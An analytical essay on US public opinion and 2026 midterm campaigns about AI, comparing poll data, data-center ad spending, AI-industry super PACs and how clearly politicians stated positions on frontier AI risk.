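Voters are surer about whether they want more AI regulation than about what form it should take. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about enough, while 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead. Some of that 33% may have wanted both, which wasn't an option. Still, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, so few probably have a firm view on licensing.

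Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centers, compared with 0.66 for how often they used AI, which is a habit rather than an opinion. By that standard, people's general view of AI is fairly steady. Annenberg published no correlation for the regulation question, but the overall share saying "too little" rose only slightly, from 65% to 68%.

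Voters hold their views of politicians' AI policies less firmly. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found 19% approving of Trump's handling of AI policy, 52% disapproving and 29% unsure. Among Republicans, 42% were unsure. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found 31% approving and 67% disapproving, with almost nobody undecided. The difference is more likely due to people with no real view picking a side when a poll doesn't invite them to say "not sure" than to a change in opinion.

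The September online poll also asked whether Trump gave priority to innovation or safety. Although he had called warnings about AI a hoax that week, 28% of Republicans said safety, compared with 3% of Democrats. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves, some may have assumed that Trump agreed with them. Tomz and Van Houweling found that voters were similarly optimistic about vague candidates from their own party.

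It is harder to tell whether Trump's statements changed what Republicans want. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's late September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, a gap of 22 points. Republicans might have followed Trump's lead between the two polls, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, and Annenberg had already found a 22-point gap on regulation in June and July. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a random half of respondents Trump's position before asking for theirs.

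In a March 2025 Pew survey reported by Mahoning Matters, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Republicans are generally less supportive of regulating AI, so their greater trust probably reflects who was president.

### Which party voters trusted

For most of 2026, neither party had much of an advantage on AI. Voters in an NBC News poll of 27 February to 3 March trusted neither to handle it adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026). Democrats led by 51% to 46% when Fox News asked in April which party would do better (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). AP-NORC's September poll, which let people reject both parties, found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

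After the elections, CNN's Harry Enten cited polling that gave Democrats a 12-point advantage on AI, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Floored by Trump's 'Gift' to Democrats*. The lead may have grown, but the questions behind the 5-, 2- and 12-point figures differ too much to establish a trend. Democrats were also becoming more popular in general. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, their approval rose 7 points in a month, and voters trusted them more than Trump and the Republicans on 13 of 14 issues. A Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats an even larger lead, 21 points among battleground voters, but that lead concerns only data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026).

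### Which conditions for vagueness hold?

The polls establish only whether voters want more or less AI regulation, so a candidate can match their preference without naming a policy. Promising "guardrails" signals agreement with a majority that wants more regulation, without the risk of dividing it over a specific proposal like licensing. Parties may therefore stay vague, although the simple median-voter model predicts that both will clearly promise more regulation if most voters want it.

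Low salience reduces the electoral reward for backing a specific AI rule. Suppose AI policy decides the votes of 2 people in every 100. If they support a rule by 70% to 30%, a candidate who backs it gains 1.4 votes per hundred and loses 0.6, a net gain of 0.8. If they split evenly, the candidate gains no votes on net and may still annoy a donor or colleague.

Glazer's condition, that candidates don't know what the median voter wants, holds for how strict the rules should be. Page's argument that candidates can talk about other issues applies to frontier AI risk as long as few voters raise it themselves. Shepsle's model requires voters to be risk-seeking, and the polls don't show whether they are.

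Aragones and Postlewaite's model requires an issue on which no option is the first choice of most voters. The question of who should lead on AI doesn't qualify, because 52% prefer the federal government. The choice between a new agency and an existing department might qualify, but these polls didn't cover it.

Voters' distrust is a problem for vague candidates. In Kartik and colleagues' model, voters give a politician discretion only if they think the politician wants nearly what they want. The 39% who trust neither party on AI have little reason to think so, and they should prefer a promise that limits what the politician can do. Partisans are more trusting, so a vague position may be safer with a party's own supporters than with the people it still has to win over.

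Data centers meet fewer of these conditions. Opposition to them is large and growing in both parties, and voters can easily picture the remedy of not building one nearby. If vagueness helps parties anywhere in AI policy, it should help them more on frontier AI risk than on data centers.

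## How clear were American campaigns about AI in 2026?

Candidates in both parties criticized data centers, often in expensive ads, and some promised to halt construction, much as polls on data centers would predict. It is harder to tell what they said about frontier AI risk, because the researchers and journalists who counted campaign ads in 2026 mostly counted mentions of data centers. Their figures also show only whether a candidate raised a subject or took a side on it, not whether the candidate told voters what they would do.

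### Which side were the ads on?

Pew Research Center (2026) collected all 20,751 political ads mentioning data centers that ran on Facebook or Instagram in the United States from 1 January to 24 October. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labeled each ad as critical of data centers, supportive or without a clear stance. Pew published the critical and supportive shares for January and October, and the share without a clear stance is the remainder.

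| Stance on data centers | January | October (to the 24th) |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 42% | 3% |
| Critical | 31% | 57% |
| No clear stance | 27% | 40% |

The share of supportive ads fell by 39 percentage points, while the share of critical ads rose by 26 and the share with no clear stance rose by 13. Some advertisers may have switched from defending data centers to mentioning them without taking a position. But Pew didn't follow the same advertisers over time, and two-thirds of the ads ran in the last 90 days of the period, so new advertisers could account for much of the change.

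The labels are fairly reliable. On 300 ads that trained people had also coded, the model was right 95% of the time. If it mislabeled 5% of the ads in each month, the errors could explain at most 10 of the 13 points, and only if those in one month all pushed the opposite way from those in the other, which is very unlikely. However, 95% is an average over all of Pew's questions, including easy ones such as whether an ad mentioned water, and the model may have done worse on stance. Its average F1 score, which drops when a model misses uncommon cases or flags them wrongly, was 0.88.

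An ad without a clear stance isn't necessarily ambiguous on purpose. It might invite people to a town hall about a proposed data center, or name the issue in a list. Ads that promoted a particular candidate made up 39% of spending after late July. Most of these were critical, whichever party the candidate belonged to, and fewer than 1% were supportive, so the share with no clear stance could be anything below half. Of the other ads, most of which advocacy groups paid for, 56% were critical, 13% were supportive and 31% had no clear stance.

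Pew also coded the ads by topic and found that 30% mentioned large corporations, 24% energy use, 17% environmental effects and 15% water. The other two topics were jobs and taxes. None of the six concerns AI models, so the data can't show whether an ad about a data center also warned about the AI systems running inside it.

### What did the ads promise?

NPR looked at television and other ads using data from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. According to KERA News' *Voters are fed up with data centers*, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and August on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. NPR found that the two parties made largely the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need reining in.

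Two of these ads show that a critical ad can commit a candidate to little. One group spent $634,795 in August telling Wisconsin voters that David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor, would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket." In Florida, a group supporting the Republican nominee, Byron Donalds, paid over $2.5 million for an ad in which Donalds promised to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates" and to fight for "a ratepayer protection plan".

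Both ads clearly take a side, but neither explains how the candidate would keep bills down. Crowley's could describe a ban, a special electricity tariff or an end to tax breaks. In the PBS report *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, by Desjardins and Anderson, Donalds said, "You don't need a yearlong moratorium," but a voter who saw only his ad could easily have guessed that he supported one. The ads are vague by the standard used for frontier AI, although Pew's method would presumably label them as critical, which would make them clear by its measure.

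Ad counts also leave out candidates who take positions elsewhere. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio who had championed data centers as lieutenant governor, wasn't airing ads about them when NPR did its analysis. But he had introduced a bill to protect ratepayers from the increases that data centers can cause, which is more specific than either ad.

### Which party talked about data centers more?

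*The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, counts races instead of ads. The group, which urges Democrats to campaign against large technology companies, searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts from 1 July to 30 October for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" near a political "paid for by" notice. It also looked through Meta's and Google's ad libraries. It found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races, 100 of them for the House.

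| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' Facebook and Instagram ads on data centers | 72% | 15% | Late July–October | Pew Research Center |
| Ads mentioning data centers | 127 | 67 | January–August | KERA News |
| Spending on those ads | Over $21 million | Over $22 million | January–August | KERA News |
| Campaigns with "tech accountability" ads | 125 | 28 | July–October | Tech Oversight |

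The parties were close to even only in spending, in large part because of Georgia, where more than half of the Republican money went. In that state's race for governor, groups spent $12.8 million on nine ads that mentioned data centers. Six urged voters to reject Burt Jones, a Republican who lost a June runoff to another Republican. Much of the Republican spending therefore came from a fight within the party, months before the general election.

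Tech Oversight's ratio of more than four to one probably overstates the gap in the other direction. When searching the digital libraries, its staff gave priority to candidates and prominent groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which both mainly support Democrats. The search terms also don't match AI closely. An ad attacking "big tech" over tax breaks would count even if it never mentioned AI. None of the listed terms refers to superintelligence, so an ad about it might not count, although the staff also accepted "similar phrases".

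The two parties' campaigns add up to 153, which is 17 more than the number of races, so both sides ran such ads in only about 17 races. Seven of those were among the 19 races for governor. NPR's figures also show a concentration in races for governor, with about $32 million spent there, compared with $8 million on House races and $5.3 million on Senate races. Governors and local officials have far more say than Congress over whether a data center gets built. Most proposals on frontier AI are federal, though governors can sign state AI laws. Much of the advertising on data centers was therefore for candidates who would have little to do with federal rules on AI models.

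Estimates of total ad spending vary widely. Tech Oversight cites $60 million for ads about tech accountability and AI, while Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts spending by Democratic campaigns and their allies on ads against data centers alone at $140 million. Late spending and outside groups might explain some of the difference, but the gap is too large to treat either figure as precise.

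The Wesleyan Media Project's still larger estimate of $187 million is for ads that campaigns made with AI, not ads about AI. One such ad showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and allies hidden inside a Trojan horse. More than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), whereas spending on ads about AI leaned Democratic.

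Politicians' posts and statements also changed. The Washington Post's *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026) reported in August that Republicans' public statements about data centers had turned sharply negative within six months. According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), the Post's analysis of posts from 2024 to 2026 found Republicans more negative than Democrats. That is surprising, because Clara Ence Morse, a Post reporter, told PBS in August that Republicans had flipped only in the previous few weeks, following the Democrats. In both accounts, the two parties moved in the same direction.

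### What did candidates put on their websites?

Campaign websites are a better place to look for policy than 30-second ads, because they have more room and the campaign chooses the topics. The Post analyzed 1,200 campaign sites of people still running for the Senate, the House or governor on 10 August, according to World Journal's *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見 關注度勝以色列、種族主義*. Hundreds of candidates had set out positions on AI or data centers, and the issue appeared in nearly 40% of races. A race presumably counted if any candidate mentioned the subject, so the share of candidates who did would be lower.

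Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* gives the Post's breakdown by party, but its wording is misleading. It describes Democrats as speaking about "broad AI harms" 90% of the time and Republicans 10%. These figures are almost certainly each party's share of the mentions of each topic, because all seven pairs add up to exactly 100, which would be very unlikely if each number described one party's candidates separately.

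| Topic on campaign websites | Democrats' share | Republicans' share |
|---|---|---|
| Broad AI harms | 90% | 10% |
| Data centers | 84% | 16% |
| Police and military use | 77% | 23% |
| Children's safety | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Broad AI benefits | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

Read this way, the figures don't show how many candidates in either party discussed a topic. Suppose 200 Democrats and 50 Republicans wrote about AI, and half of each group mentioned jobs. Democrats would account for 80% of the mentions, even though both parties were equally likely to raise the issue. Democrats' 70% share of mentions of AI's benefits makes sense because they wrote more about AI overall. Comparisons between topics are safer. For example, Republicans' share of mentions of China was far higher than their share of all AI mentions.

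Desjardins and Anderson reported that data centers accounted for by far the largest share of the AI policies on these sites. Morse told them that the debate had no settled party lines, so a candidate's place on the left or right didn't predict their stance on AI the way it does on abortion or immigration. Political experts who spoke to the Post also thought neither party had yet set out a clear position that appealed to voters worried about AI.

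None of the seven topics is specific to frontier AI risk. "Broad AI harms" could cover anything from extinction to low-quality AI videos, and a section on national security might discuss export controls without mentioning cyberattacks by AI systems. The Post also collected the sites a month before a departing Anthropic researcher's September warning, which prompted several politicians to take positions.

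### How clear were members of Congress?

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard uses votes and public statements to rate every sitting member of Congress on five issues, from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"). The parties' average ratings were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Newsweek used the ratings mainly to compare the incumbents who lost in November with those who kept their seats.

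The scale runs from skeptic to booster, so it doesn't measure clarity. A member who wants strict testing of models but voted to block state AI laws could score 3, and so could one who has always called for moderate rules. Party averages hide even more, because a party whose members all score 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5. Voters would find the second party's position much harder to identify.

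It is also unclear how much evidence the ratings were based on. A reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, tried to classify every member of Congress's attitude to AI but found enough material for only 256, fewer than half. The reporter emailed all of them to check the results and got ten interviews and 38 written statements, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. If the record hadn't grown much by the time Newsweek made its ratings, many of them were based on very little. Votes don't help much either, because the Senate's near-unanimous vote against the ban on state AI rules doesn't show which senators want strict rules and which object to federal interference.

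*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one attempt to measure concern about frontier AI itself, though it covers Congress rather than campaigns. The writer had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) and how worried they were about existential risk. Few members had made statements that took such systems seriously, and those who had did not stand out on a left–right scale. The writer warned that the scores were subjective and noisy, and that politicians constantly change their minds. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably don't reflect the statements of September 2026.

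### Ads from AI groups that left AI out

Two networks of super PACs entered the campaign because of AI policy, yet many of their ads didn't mention it. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favor light federal rules over differing state ones. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and it had raised more than $75 million by June 2026, according to WYSU (2026). Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

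Both networks spend through groups whose names reveal little about their purpose. Leading the Future's include American Mission and Think Big, and Public First's allies include Defending Our Values PAC and Jobs and Democracy PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator known for supporting AI safety rules. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so most voters in close November races saw little of their advertising.

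American Mission's ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, is typical. It promoted Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". Gold (2025) reported for CNN, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, that the closest the ad came to mentioning AI was a reference to American technology investment and beating China. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it. Its television ad for another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, promised to "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. Voters could learn much more from Steinmann's website, which had a section on AI that called for cutting regulation to stay ahead of China.

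Ads elsewhere followed the same pattern. ArcaMax (2026) quotes one that praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma", and another that relied on President Trump's endorsement of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The Texas Tribune found that most ads from AI-linked super PACs didn't explicitly mention AI. The Tribune didn't publish a count, and its reporting covered Texas early in the year, so the national share is unknown.

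The network was sometimes explicit about AI policy, as in December 2025, when Think Big attacked Bores for wanting states to regulate AI. A later ad from a Leading the Future affiliate focused on immigration instead. It criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, which does business with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and its narrator said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", as CNN's Wright reported. Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's backers. Leading the Future also set up an offshoot, Build American AI, to run issue ads for federal rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

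A voter who traced an ad back to its funders could still misjudge the candidate. Public First Action lists preserving states' authority over AI among its priorities. But Defending Our Values, the Republican-leaning group aligned with it, spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer in Texas. Mealer wanted "uniform regulations" across the country and promised to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Leading the Future funded a PAC that supported Donalds in Florida, whose allies were airing ads about data centers raising bills.

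### Clear on data centers, less so on frontier AI

The clearest promises about AI in 2026 concerned data centers. Francesca Hong, who ran unsuccessfully for the Democratic nomination for governor of Wisconsin, called for "a full moratorium until we have the new regulations we need". When organizers at one forum asked candidates to hold up a "yes" or "no" paddle to show whether they supported pausing data centers, only Hong held up "yes", according to Semafor's *Progressives' Midwest insurgency is powered by the growing data center backlash*. The other candidates made their opposition to a pause just as clear. At a later debate, all of Hong's rivals said they would end tax incentives for data centers and require union labor to build them.

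Republicans made similar promises. NHPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that in Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, the nominee for governor, called for legislation on data centers and a moratorium on building them until it passed, after the Democrat, Amy Acton, had proposed a "conditional moratorium". Both plans resemble conditional commitments, which bind a candidate more firmly when the candidate clearly defines what would end the pause. El-Sayed told a rally outside a Michigan data center that officials could not approve any more "until we have federal-level guardrails." The first half of the promise is precise, but "federal-level guardrails" could mean rules for the buildings or for the AI inside them, and almost any federal law might satisfy the condition.

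Voters have a harder time separating data centers from AI models. Brookings argues that people have come to use data centers to express wider worries about AI, partly because local permits give communities a chance to block them. If so, some voters may have assumed that a candidate who opposed a data center would be strict about AI generally, even though the candidate had said nothing about AI models. The two subjects are also linked in practice, because a national ban on new data centers would limit the computing power available for training frontier models, whatever its supporters intended.

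Preemption was a partial exception to the silence about AI rules. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that in late October a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together launched a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans over their 2025 vote for a budget bill that included the ten-year ban on state AI rules. The group chose the subject because its polls in those districts found more concern about blocking state rules than about data centers. Voters learned something definite from the ads about the Republicans' records, but the vote was on a whole budget, so it was weak evidence of each member's views on AI. The attacks on the ban also didn't show which AI rules the Democratic challengers would support.

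The most specific proposals on frontier AI came in statements and on websites. According to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), at least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, responded within a day to the warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing models without certification. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut asked for "a regulatory system that allows the research to continue" without destroying humanity, which is a general goal rather than a specific rule. El-Sayed's website explained his positions on AI and data centers in separate policy documents.

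None of these datasets includes a count of ads or websites that mentioned catastrophic risk, pre-release testing or licensing, and there doesn't seem to be a published count elsewhere. Tech Oversight noted that some candidates' ads warned about AI's dangers but didn't say how many. The evidence that campaigns were vaguer about frontier AI than about data centers therefore comes from examples and from the topics researchers chose to count. Researchers may have left out frontier AI because candidates rarely raised it, but the omission could also have hidden some who did.

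The Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) is a possible model for measuring how clear campaigns were. In August 2024, the advocacy group checked the websites of 30 candidates for president, vice president and the Senate. It graded a site red if it didn't mention AI, yellow if it mentioned AI without a specific proposal and green if it had at least one. Red corresponds to silence and yellow roughly to vague wording. A proposal on any AI topic was enough for green, so a candidate with a plan for deepfakes and nothing on dangerous models would have been graded green. Grading data centers and frontier AI separately would fix that, and would show how many candidates had a specific proposal on data centers but didn't mention frontier AI.

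## Why did so many American politicians avoid a clear position on frontier AI?

In August 2026, reporters asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they backed a moratorium on data centers and whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that only one directly answered the question about Sanders's call. None supported the call and almost none criticized it. About half didn't reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

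Several of those who replied were much clearer about data centers than about AI itself. The chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York pointed out that she was leading the House bill for a data center moratorium, but declined to comment on halting AI. Ro Khanna wanted a pause on data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but said only that AI should follow the principles of the pope's encyclical. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, said a pause was "fine — but then what?", and went on to talk about permits and energy infrastructure.

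These offices were evidently willing to answer questions about AI, so a lack of staff or interest can't be the whole reason for their silence on frontier models. But the question about data centers was easier, because most voters oppose having them near their homes, while halting AI development is close to the most restrictive policy possible. A candidate could reject a halt and still have a definite view on licensing, which Axios didn't ask about.

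The August replies therefore show that politicians avoided a clear position, but not why. The reason could be strategy, honest uncertainty, a split within the party or low salience, and insiders have offered evidence for all four.

### What consultants told Democrats

The best evidence that this ambiguity was strategic comes from April 2026. According to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*, leading party consultants had advised Democrats running in the midterms not to antagonize pro-AI campaign groups, which had amassed more than $300 million. Party strategists and people close to four campaigns confirmed this anonymously. The consultants knew from the Democrats' internal polling that tougher AI rules had wide support, but they thought that clearly supporting them might hurt candidates more than it helped.

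Alex Jacquez, head of policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative and a former White House adviser, said a candidate had little to gain from a position that might bring $20 million of hostile spending into the race, so "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who had been raising money for Democrats around the country, agreed that corporate money has a chilling effect on both parties.

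This evidence of intent is secondhand. Jacquez and Kelly were describing other people's campaigns, and no candidate told the Financial Times that they had kept quiet because of the money, though few would admit it. The advice was also only to avoid antagonizing the groups, which a candidate could do by speaking vaguely or by staying silent.

Consultants took the threat seriously because they had seen something similar in 2024. That year the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $130 million and helped defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and longtime critic of crypto. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase and a key Fairshake donor, wrote afterwards that Washington had learned that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". Some of the people who worked on the crypto campaign now work for Leading the Future.

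An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought the AI super PACs had a similar purpose. She said a single junior member of Congress would be unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI regulation, but that a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates.

A threat like this can work even if the groups rarely carry it out. In the earlier example, where AI decided 2 votes in every hundred, backing a popular rule gained a candidate a net 0.8 votes per hundred. If taking that position has a one-in-four chance of provoking an attack, the candidate does better by staying quiet whenever the attack would lose them more than 3.2 votes per hundred. If AI decided 10 votes in every hundred, the gain would be 4, and the attack would have to lose them more than 16. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how low salience and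 fear of donors reinforce each other. A politician who avoids a clear position for strategic reasons can therefore still become clearer when voters start to care about AI.

Leading the Future also had much more money than the side favoring stricter rules. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At the end of June, the network had $31 million available for the midterms, while the super PAC Public First had about $494,000 and its affiliate for Democrats had about $1.3 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic had confirmed in April that its donation to the side favoring stricter rules could not be used to directly influence elections. A candidate who provoked Leading the Future therefore could not count on equal help from the other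 side.

Leading the Future also offered rewards. In April it endorsed five House Democrats. One was a co-chair of the House Democratic Commission on AI, for which Hakeem Jeffries had chosen mostly moderate, pro-business leaders. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, said it would support candidates who wanted "a clear and consistent national framework". Like "a national standard", that phrase is safe to use with both donors and worried voters, much like the ambiguous positions in Alesina and Holden's model of donations. But the endorsed members may already have held these views.

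Some strategists thought the advice was wrong. Cooper Teboe, who works for Khanna, called criticism of AI "about the best fight you can politically take on right now". Alyssa Cass, a consultant to Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom Leading the Future had attacked, blamed "a culture of fear". Both worked for politicians who had already criticized the industry, which gave them a reason to say this. Still, their disagreement shows that Democrats were openly debating whether taking a clear position would help them politically. The Financial Times found only a handful of other Democratic candidates who had put AI at the center of their campaigns, among them Abdul El-Sayed and Mallory McMorrow in Michigan and Scott Wiener in California.

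### When silence follows a meeting with lobbyists

Other evidence fits the donor explanation but doesn't establish it. Common Dreams' *Does Swarm of Lobbyists at Governors Summit Help Explain Democrats' Silence* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies sent lobbyists to a December 2025 meeting of Democratic governors in Phoenix. Newsom and the governors of Michigan, Kentucky and Maryland reportedly met the lobbyists. Trump then signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from them. Democratic governors said little publicly about the order, while three Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, continued to object to federal interference.

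The governors' silence is surprising, because the order came from the other party's president and threatened their own laws. But nobody has reported what the lobbyists asked for or how the governors replied. The governors may have preferred to leave the matter to their attorneys general, or thought that few voters would notice. The meeting could explain the difference between the parties only if Republican governors had less contact with lobbyists, and Common Dreams doesn't show that they did.

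### A party with two arguments

Democrats also disagreed with one another. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (December 2025) described one camp that wanted to embrace AI to beat China and win the jobs that data centers bring, and another that wanted to slow the industry down and regulate it more.

A month later, an anonymous House Democratic staffer told Axios that following Sanders and condemning data centers might have "a political upside" but carried "equal political risk", because the party could look one-sided. Consultants and advocates added that some Democrats feared losing even more support in Silicon Valley. This is a rare example of a party insider weighing the votes on each side, but the remark concerned data centers, and one staffer can't speak for the caucus.

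Activists weren't united either. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes a large progressive conference in June where campaign technology firms were selling AI tools while protesters held up signs saying "AI don't vote". At one workshop, about half the participants said they used AI regularly, and roughly as many thought it caused more problems than it solved. Most of this argument was about whether progressives should use AI at all, and people could take either side without having a view on loss of control.

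If the split among congressional Democrats were the main cause, rank-and-file members would sound more definite than their leaders, and often they did. Jeffries asked for "decisive action," while Khanna and Greg Casar named specific rules. But the split can't directly explain the silence of Harris, who held no office and had no caucus to keep together. It could have affected her indirectly, because a candidate for the nomination needs votes from both camps. In that case the split would be a reason for strategic ambiguity rather than a competing explanation.

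Some evidence from the same period supports low salience as an explanation. According to the column that recounted Ed Markey's promise of hearings, AI admittedly wasn't a top issue for most voters, apart from its effect on electricity bills, and parties rarely write new platforms for midterms, as Axios noted. Mark Warner's plea for help from people who work in AI is still the plainest statement of honest uncertainty. Emanuel's "then what?" may also reflect honest uncertainty, since it is a fair question about any pause.

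### What changed in September

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

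Researchers had resigned with warnings before, but this time more politicians responded. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that the lawmakers who reacted included some who didn't often join debates about governing AI. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat said in Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

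OpenAI said on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked for more government oversight.

The three prominent Democrats who hadn't replied to Axios in August all took public positions within four weeks. On national television on 13 September, Buttigieg called for a "kill switch" for rogue AI and for rules that officials could revise every 30 days. Harris called for slowing down advanced AI development. Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing and then, on 18 September, issued an executive order to bring them into force sooner (Curi, 2026, *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*).

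Candidates in smaller races changed less. Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* found that AI was a weaker issue in many local contests, where some people feared the kind of spending that Bores had faced. At a rally on 16 September in a competitive New York House district, the Democrat Cait Conley won cheers for promising to ban data centers, but speakers didn't directly mention AI itself or its risks.

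The donor explanation would predict that difference. A few million dollars of attack ads can shape how voters see a little-known House candidate, but would do much less to a governor they already know. Low salience would also predict it, because a House candidate has less reason to discuss a national issue that few local voters raise. The reported fear of spending is some evidence for the donor explanation, though the story doesn't identify who expressed it.

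The research firm Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 X posts from accounts linked to 21 potential Democratic candidates and found that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*). Mentions nearly tripled in press releases from 16 of the candidates who held office. The most common subjects were data centers and phone bans in schools, so most of the growth may have been unrelated to frontier AI. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of technology. The published figures don't show how much of the rise came after Coxon's resignation.

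### How precise were the new positions?

Some Democrats who spoke up in September were clearer than others. The table compares six of them by whether a voter could name an event that would break their promise.

| Politician | Position after Coxon's resignation | What would break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | Pause until a regulator has set rules; permanent ban on superintelligence | Abandoning or voting against the bill |
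| Khanna | Federal agency; criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Voting against certification |
| Newsom | Faster start for California's auditing laws; work on "kill switches" | Missing the earlier start; nothing definite on kill switches |
| Pritzker | Companies follow their own safety plans, with a yearly outside report | Weakening the reports |
| Kelly | Tax on leading AI companies to support workers | Dropping the tax, but it isn't about frontier AI risk |
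| Shapiro | Federal rules on oversight and transparency; possibly slower development | Very little |

Casar's bill and Khanna's proposals go well beyond what current federal law requires. By late September, both Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez were cosponsoring the Sanders–Casar bill, so their August replies weren't a reliable guide to what they would support a month later. Khanna's change was the more striking, since in August he had avoided the question about halting AI, and he represents Silicon Valley.

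Newsom took precise positions, but on measures that the leading companies accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the two bills he signed, and Curi reported that his position on kill switches matched work the companies were already doing. He had vetoed a stronger safety bill in 2024. He seems to have chosen the clear position with the least political risk, although he may also think that rules work better when the industry agrees to them.

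A state advisory committee has since recommended that officials have the power to limit the development of systems that could cause a catastrophe, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026). This gives him a harder choice, and his response will reveal more about his view of frontier AI risk than the September order did.

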